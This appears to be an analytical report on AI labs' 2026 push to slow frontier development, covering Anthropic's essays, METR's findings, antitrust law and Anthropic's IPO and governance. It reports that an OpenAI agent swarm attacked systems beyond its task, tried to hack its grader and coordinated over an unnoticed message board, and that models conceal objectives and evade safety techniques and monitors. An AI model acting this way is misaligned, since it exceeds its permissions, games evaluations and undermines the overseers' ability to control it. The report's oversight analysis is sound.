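Much of the case for pacing concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and offered internal evidence. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic's paper warned that AI systems might design and train their successors within two years and called on the major developers to slow down or pause for a time. Fudan's article adds that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier.

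By the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

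The Hugging Face incident made the idea more urgent. During a cybersecurity test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the software that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But Mowshowitz notes in the newsletter post *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company found this out only after the attack. Many people who had trusted developers to supervise their own models lost some of that trust.

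In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that AI companies were not developing the technology responsibly (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). He also urged researchers at other developers to consider whether to continue (Fortune, 2026). His post drew more than 115 million views within about a day, and he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the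 danger.

### Three steps, one of them binding

Four days later, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every frontier developer should behave as if the incident had been its own.

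Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when Elon Musk and others called for one. The models of that time could not deceive or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them would not have taught researchers much about those dangers. Today's models can, and he believed that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

| Step in the September essay | What it involves | Did it bind Anthropic at once? |
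|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get continuing, employee-like access, check safety practices and training methods, and report incidents | Yes |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support | No |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and ways to verify them | No |

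The only binding step opened Anthropic to inspection but did not slow its work. It could still help the other proposals succeed, because companies are unlikely to accept a limit on their progress unless they can tell whether their rivals are following it.

Altman and Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already moved from chief executive to a chairman's role in August, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Within days, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown.

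The other companies could endorse a slower pace without giving anything up. OpenAI came closest to matching Anthropic's commitment in November, when it invited four outside organisations to examine its models from within. Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced anything similar of their own. The White House accord of 29 September recommended steps like these to the whole industry, but it is not legally binding.

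### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". The difficulty is competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts hold the most obvious violations, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. For other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

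If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back every new model for 60 days, their customers would wait longer for better products, and none of the three would fall behind the others. An agreement among carmakers to delay better cars would have the same effects. A court might treat the AI developers' agreement as a limit on output, or it might weigh the effects because the agreement concerns product development. Either way, a customer who proved that the delay had cost it $10 million could claim $30 million.

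A safety motive might not protect the agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful. The companies could argue that they were setting a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently, but an agreement to wait does not easily fit that category.

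Congress could remove the antitrust risk by exempting pacing agreements from the Sherman Act. It could also require the waiting period by law, or let a regulator require it, so that each company would be obeying the law and there would be no agreement to challenge in court. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, already protects some voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises for national defence. Companies could more quickly obtain a letter from the Justice Department saying that it does not intend to sue, but states and private customers could still do so.

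Competition law still allows a company to slow down alone, and it allows rivals to ask jointly for a law. It gives Anthropic a good reason to want government help with coordination, but it does little to excuse any developer that takes no action by itself.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, soon provided an outside check on Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up his company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which began a month before the September essay. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of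 Anthropic's models. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
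| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The estimates all show that progress has sped up, but they differ on how much. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it is. The benchmarks contain tasks with clear answers, whereas much of research is deciding what to try next. Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that its best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. Their impressions are weak evidence of the company's rate of progress, because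 a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic's threshold requires, among other things, that progress be at least twice as fast as it would be without AI. As a rough calculation, if progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7. If progress tripled, the rate without AI would be 1.4 times the old one, and the multiplier would be about 2.1. METR's range therefore includes values on both sides of the threshold.

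Anthropic had sounded more certain in its public Risk Report in August, where it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, Brinsa reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was METR's second complaint of the year about such a report. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February version did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

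METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of it. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in training methods and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

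That is a reasonable defence for a company that wants the industry to slow down, since publishing methods for faster research would speed it up. But it would also let Anthropic hide something embarrassing, and METR can only tell readers that evidence is missing. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped another check altogether, a planned review of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders had little way to verify OpenAI's promise to devote a fifth of its compute to safety, and this review could have provided that kind of evidence about Anthropic.

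Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, judging by the models it expected to build.

### Employees' doubts about releasing the strongest models

On 24 November Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

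OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The report does not establish how many employees hold these views, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. But neither company dismissed the concern in its answer. Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

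Anthropic is right about internal models, and this limits what its own release pause can achieve. A model that stays inside the company can't help a stranger plan a cyberattack, but it can still escape from a test or help build a more capable successor. The public may not know it exists. A developer worried about recursive self-improvement has to restrict how its own researchers use a model, as Amodei proposed next.

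### The second essay

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, which set out five principles for legislation. The table lists each principle with the closest step Anthropic had taken.

| Principle | What the law would do | Closest step by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Regular Risk Reports |
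| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or outsiders they license, and let the government block unacceptable models | Some voluntary outside testing and reviews |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier developer to give them employee-like access | Evaluators have started work |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
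| Pacing the frontier | Block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match | A delay of at least six weeks in training the next model |

A "qualified agency" could lengthen the waiting period substantially. Amodei wants the speed limit to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He doesn't object to milder forms, such as using a model to write code that filters training data. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed all the new rules. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise quite critical, strongly agrees with him about liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

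Anthropic itself has promised to wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. It may still use the model for safety research during that time. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and the promise does not clearly cover early versions that researchers use before training ends. Embedded evaluators could check both points, though Anthropic controls their access.

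The six-week delay concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic moved its next model's start from November to January, according to Parekh. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei denied any link to a security incident and said the company would wait longer if necessary.

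### How much the delays cost

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, released Mythos 5 on 9 June and published a system card for Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps are 63 and 153 days, so a 14-day wait would have taken up 22% of the first and 9% of the second. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have been far more restrictive. It would have covered nearly all of the first gap or more, so Mythos Preview could hardly have helped to improve Mythos 5 at all. (Launch dates are an imperfect guide, because companies use models internally before they release them.)

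Even these percentages overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the old model lets them work at 2 times their unaided speed and the new one at 2.2 times. In 14 days with the old model they do 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 30.8, and they can make up the difference in about 1.3 days once the new model is available. If the new model let them work at 4 times their unaided speed, the wait would set them back 7 days. A waiting period therefore delays research only a little while each model is slightly better than the last, and more when self-improvement speeds up sharply, which is when Amodei wants it to slow development.

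*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with a mathematical model of AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. The figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and those for the waiting periods assume that a company applies the wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement.

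| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead.

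Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different delays. Amodei is measuring the delay to Anthropic's next model, which could lose the company customers. Lifland is measuring the delay to dangerous AI, which is much shorter because Anthropic's research continues and the company can use what it learns when training starts in January. METR's findings also help show how much six weeks matters. A company that progressed at twice its old rate but stopped all work for six weeks, which Anthropic is not doing, would still make about 1.8 years' worth of its old progress in a year.

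### Should the companies set their own limits?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects to letting him decide how the industry should restrain itself. Karpf, who studies technology and politics, argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He prefers stronger government enforcement, including by the FTC.

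Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to accept those supervisors. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside those employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

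METR's project gives some support to both sides. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also said that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. But unlike Arthur Andersen, it took no fee, and it published conclusions that made Anthropic's August report look too reassuring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use.

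Voluntary evaluators can reveal useful facts, but they can't make a company act on them or stop it from cancelling part of the investigation. In his second essay, Amodei calls for legally required evaluators and a government that can block models, which answers much of Karpf's objection. It can't answer all of it until Congress passes such a law, because Anthropic still chooses its own limits and can drop them.

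### Does slowing suit their finances?

Another objection is that the companies have financial reasons to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that an expensive race to build larger models may not be the best sales pitch. If every developer slowed down together, each could spend less without losing customers to the others. A common limit would also benefit whichever developer was ahead, and Karpf thought in September that this was Anthropic.

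These incentives are real, but they explain an agreed slowdown better than the steps Anthropic took alone. A company that delays alone gives rivals time to catch up, and it must normally pay for the computing power it has rented whether or not it is training a model. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning the second essay came out, so investors evidently did not expect the delays to hurt the company much. They may have liked the caution, or concluded that the steps were too small to matter.

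The explanation would be easier to test if the companies published more about their spending. Outsiders could then tell whether a developer had cut its training budget and left its safety budget unchanged, or had moved money and staff into safety during the delay. The compute review that Anthropic dropped would also have helped.

### Are the steps too small?

The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI that nobody could stop, and calculated that the waits would add up to 84 days even if all progress ceased during each one. He also objected that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt this alone. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing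 so, whatever its competitors do.

Amodei would presumably reply that a developer that falls far behind can no longer influence the others. He wants Anthropic to lead a race to the top. For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's embedded assessments, which followed Anthropic's commitment by about two months, are consistent with this account, although OpenAI also had to respond to the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz doubts that the benefits of this strategy outweigh the harm, because competition from Anthropic at the frontier also encourages its rivals to go faster.

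Lifland is more favourable to the 14-day wait than Häggström is. He calls its effect "non-negligible" and thinks it would be useful for a company to practise such a wait before it needs a longer one. His main disagreement with Amodei is over how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly only if negotiations failed.

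Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants talks with China, however, and welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it would not slow development in either country.

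## Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei published his second essay. To sell them to the public, the company had to file an S-1, a registration document that describes its business, finances and risks to the US securities regulator and potential investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. It filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October and amended it in November.

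An S-1 is useful evidence because investors can sue over it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can recover their losses, up to the offering price, if the document contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's offering came to $93.5 billion, whereas New York will be able to fine a developer at most $1 million for a first misleading safety document.

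As with SpaceX's filing, the threat of a lawsuit encourages the company to list many dangers, so the warnings in the S-1 are weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. The same threat gives Anthropic reason to promise very little. If it makes a firm promise in a speech and a vaguer one in the S-1, the vaguer one probably better reflects what it feels bound to do.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

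Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. The risk factors include a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), attributes this concern to some of Anthropic's own people and to outside researchers, regulators and policymakers. Amodei is blunter when he speaks for himself, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

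Anthropic also gives more specific warnings. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". In its August Risk Report, the company argued that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, general misalignment. The warning doesn't contradict that claim, because the report assessed the models of August and the warning is about later ones. But it suggests that the same conclusion will be harder to support in future Risk Reports.

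Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The threat of lawsuits can't restrain a company much if the harm could exceed everything that the company and its insurers own.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else. An S-1 is meant to inform people who buy shares, so his objection is more to the law than to Anthropic. He argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing to one, but the company may redact them and would face much smaller penalties for misleading their readers.

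### Where the filing and the public statements differ

The table compares passages from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with what the company and its chief executive have said elsewhere. The entry on delays comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), and the entries on slowing down alone and on self-improvement are Mowshowitz's interpretations of the registration statement.

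| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What it has said elsewhere | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Amodei puts the chance of destruction at 10% to 25% | Same danger, more distant wording |
| Delaying or withholding models | Its assessments may lead it to do so | It "will pace" training and deployment | A possibility for investors, a promise to the public |
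| Forgoing profit | Directors must balance shareholders' money with the public benefit | It "will not bend" to business pressure | A duty to weigh profit, against a promise not to yield to it |
| Slowing down alone | It will accept embedded evaluators, but the rest has to apply to the whole industry | The same in September, then two short delays of its own in November | They agreed at first, and then Anthropic did more than it had told investors |
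| AI that builds better AI | This is its core business plan | The law should slow it down and prevent its most extreme form | Hard to reconcile |

Amodei made the promises in the third column at the Nasdaq on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. This was the stronger promise, though it would be harder to enforce. Investors can also sue over fraudulent speeches, but they have to prove an intent to deceive, and courts usually consider broad assurances too vague to support a claim.

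The largest difference concerns recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it plans to "close the loop" by having its models help build better ones, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The waiting period that Amodei proposed on 30 November would slow this process. A company can honestly believe both that whoever automates research first will win and that everyone should do it more slowly, and Amodei objects mainly to the most extreme form of self-improvement. But Anthropic has told its shareholders that their investment depends on something it wants the government to restrict, so it has a large financial interest in how strict the law is.

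*Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei told CNBC recent progress was like a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He suggested driving at 90 and using the rest of the gain for safety. By that analogy, Anthropic would still move 50% faster than it used to.

Safety is also part of what Anthropic sells to businesses. Amodei has written that the company wants to show "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", and the company lists his personal reputation among the risks to its business. Yet the S-1 also covers cautious decisions that put customers off. Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, however the courts rule. It also discusses its policy of keeping data from its Fable models to detect misuse.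 Mowshowitz includes this policy among the reasons for a weaker summer.

### Revenue, cash and computing bills

The revenue, margin and cash figures below come from Mowshowitz, who takes the third-quarter results from Bloomberg. The figures for computing bills come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which reports on the amendment of 10 November.

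| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months |
| Adjusted operating margin, same quarter | 11% |
| Cash flow, first half of 2026 | $3.9 billion |
| Cash on hand before the listing | $131 billion |
| Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, up to 2045 | $900.9 billion |
| Part due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
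| Part expected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |

Earlier reports gave smaller totals for the obligations. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) put future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion, and Mowshowitz estimated all the commitments at about $800 billion. The "giant losses" are less alarming than they sound, because Anthropic's recorded loss of about $80 billion did not use any cash. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and it recorded the loss because the notes' value rose with the share price.

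Anthropic's main financial risk is its computing bills. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay them even though its customers can leave at any time. Obligations of $70.7 billion a year average $17.7 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter, so the company has to keep growing to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. If the total for 2030 includes the first year's bills, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year.

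### Who can delay a release

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh safety against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this freedom was not enough for the problems very powerful AI would cause, so it gave five trustees with no financial stake in the company a say in choosing the directors.

| Who | Power over a risky release | Main limit |
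|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead | Need approval from the board and the Trust if they rely heavily on the risk from rivals' models |
| Board of seven | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and has a safety and risk committee | Neither the Trust nor the founders fully control a majority |
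| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors, and can demand an outside review of a Risk Report | Has no say in daily decisions |
| Seven co-founders | Hold one special share with 50.1% of the general vote | Cannot dissolve the Trust unless all seven agree |
| Employees | Hold special shares that carry votes on a few matters | Have no vote on a release |
| Outside shareholders | Can sell their shares, or go to court to enforce the Trust's terms | Need at least 10% of certain votes for a year before they can enforce those terms |

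Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and the shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. News reports often simplify this arrangement and say that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors.

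NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholder votes. The need for unanimity gives the Trust some protection, because any one co-founder could block its dissolution.

Shareholders who want to enforce the Trust's terms in court face a much higher barrier. Sharma explains that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and until the case ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 10% stake would cost roughly $150 billion, or somewhat less because some shares have no vote. The entire public offering was only about 6% of the company. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting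 this test, but they are also the most likely parties to a dispute about it. Shareholders keep their other legal rights, including the right to sue over the S-1.

### What happens if safety staff want 90 more days

Sharma suggests that every AI company should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before it approves a launch. For example, Anthropic might have promised customers a new model when its safety staff ask for 90 more days because the model sometimes seems to hide what it is doing.

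Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether to agree to the delay, and nobody else would need to approve it if they did. If they refused, the staff could take their objection to the board's safety committee, and California's SB 53 would protect an employee who reported a catastrophic risk to the state. The board could order a delay, but it isn't clear that managers would have to ask it first. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

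If the board did vote, and the three directors elected by the Trust wanted to delay the release while the three elected by the founders did not, the seventh director would decide. The Trust could not replace that director without the founders' consent. Its power to replace its own three directors would not help, since they already agree with it. The Trust could block the release directly only if managers justified it mainly by the risk that rivals already create. Managers who argued that their own safeguards were sufficient would not need the Trust's approval.

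The delay would cost Anthropic less than its computing bills. About $17.4 billion of those bills would fall due in 90 days, but Anthropic would owe that money whether or not it released the model. It would keep its existing customers, at least for a while, but it would lose growth. If its revenue would otherwise have risen by 45% again, and the new model were responsible for all of that rise, the delay would cost about $7.5 billion in revenue. That is a high estimate, because older models also attract customers, and it is only about 6% of the cash Anthropic held before the listing.

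Anthropic could therefore afford to wait, but waiting would do it some harm. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was only about $1.8 billion, and it would still have to pay for the computing power it had reserved, so losing several billion in revenue could easily turn a profitable quarter into a loss. Shareholders might also react more strongly than the lost revenue would justify. A 5% fall from the offering price would take $75 billion off the company's market value, ten times the revenue it had given up. A rival could also use the three months to catch up.

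The same delay will be harder to afford later. At $117 billion a year, computing bills would come to almost $29 billion over 90 days. Sharma wants companies to set aside money in advance for such delays. He also thinks that anyone who overrides a safety objection should have to record the reasons before the release, so that the board and the Trust would at least know there had been a disagreement.

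### Can the Trust withstand the money?

Ordinary shareholders in Anthropic mainly influence its share price. They can't outvote the founders, and the law doesn't require the directors to choose the most profitable option. Critics of the listing often assume that these shareholders will now force the company to put profit first. Tangermann (2026), for example, writes in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that it will be "first and foremost" beholden to them.

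That influence could still be strong, because the people who run Anthropic own so many of its shares. NPR reports that each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion. That averages almost $44 million each, although the actual amounts must vary enormously. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken their financial incentive, but the pledge is voluntary.

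Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School worries about what employees might do in a dispute over whether to delay a model's release for a few more months. He told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to gain power as founders leave, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

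Stavros Gadinis of UC Berkeley School of Law told Ortutay that if the trustees disagreed with a decision, they would have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. Ann Lipton of the University of Colorado Law School thinks the founders and the Trust hold the real power, so the public can only decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests. The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the structure one of the most interesting governance experiments he had seen, but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

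None of these scholars claims that the Trust has already failed, and no public dispute has tested it. Gadinis also sees a benefit in the listing, which he expects to make Anthropic more open because a public company has to answer more questions.

Anthropic responds that money makes it more independent. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company was now in a stronger financial position, which "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". His argument holds for a short delay. Even if Anthropic had no revenue, the $131 billion it held before the listing would cover its computing bills for about 22 months at the first year's rate. But that means it could already afford a delay without selling any shares. The argument is weaker for the longer term, because Anthropic has promised to pay almost seven times that $131 billion for computing power and other purchases. It can meet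 those obligations only if its revenue keeps growing, which requires new models.

### The listing and the share price

The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement (a sale to selected investors) raised another $26 billion. Anthropic's banks then sold extra shares, which brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to IANS's *Anthropic slides nearly 10 pc after blockbuster IPO debut* (2026). Some of that money went to existing shareholders who sold shares, rather than to Anthropic.

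Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because a public benefit corporation doesn't put profit first. The offering was still the biggest ever, but nobody can know whether investors would have paid more for an ordinary company with the same business.

| Date in November 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Offering price | $83 |
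| 19 November | Rose by as much as 39% and closed at $97.17, up 17% |
| 20 November | Fell by as much as 12%, to $85.12 |
| 24 November | Fell by 9%, to below the offering price |
| 30 November | Rose by about 8% in the morning, as Amodei's second essay came out |

The 8% rise in the last row does not show that investors reward caution. The share moved by at least 9% on three of its first four trading days, when Anthropic had announced no slowdown, so a rise of 8% was not unusual. It had also traded for only six days before the essay, which is too short a time to establish how much it normally moves in a day. The 8% figure is also from the morning rather than the close of trading.

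Much of the movement in Anthropic's share price had little to do with the company itself. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) calls Anthropic a widely used proxy for AI investment. When it fell on 20 November, other AI shares were falling too. Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026) reports that the computing companies CoreWeave and Nebius fell by 8% on 24 November. To isolate the effect of the essay, an analyst would have to subtract the movement of the sector. If, for example, AI shares rose by 4% that morning and Anthropic usually moves one and a half times as much as they do, the sector would explain 6 of the 8 percentage points.

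Even the remaining 2 points might reflect a hope that the proposed law would slow Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, rather than approval of its caution. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), published in early December on the German investor site FinanzNachrichten, described an impressive recovery in the share price but said that Amodei's calls for a possible brake on AI were causing unease. A better test of investors' approval would be how they react over several months to a delay that makes Anthropic miss a revenue forecast.

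A protester also reacted to the listing, carrying a sign outside Anthropic's headquarters with a line from a television comedy sketch about Amodei: "I urge you to urge me to stop." *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and parts of the AI safety movement that helped create it.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

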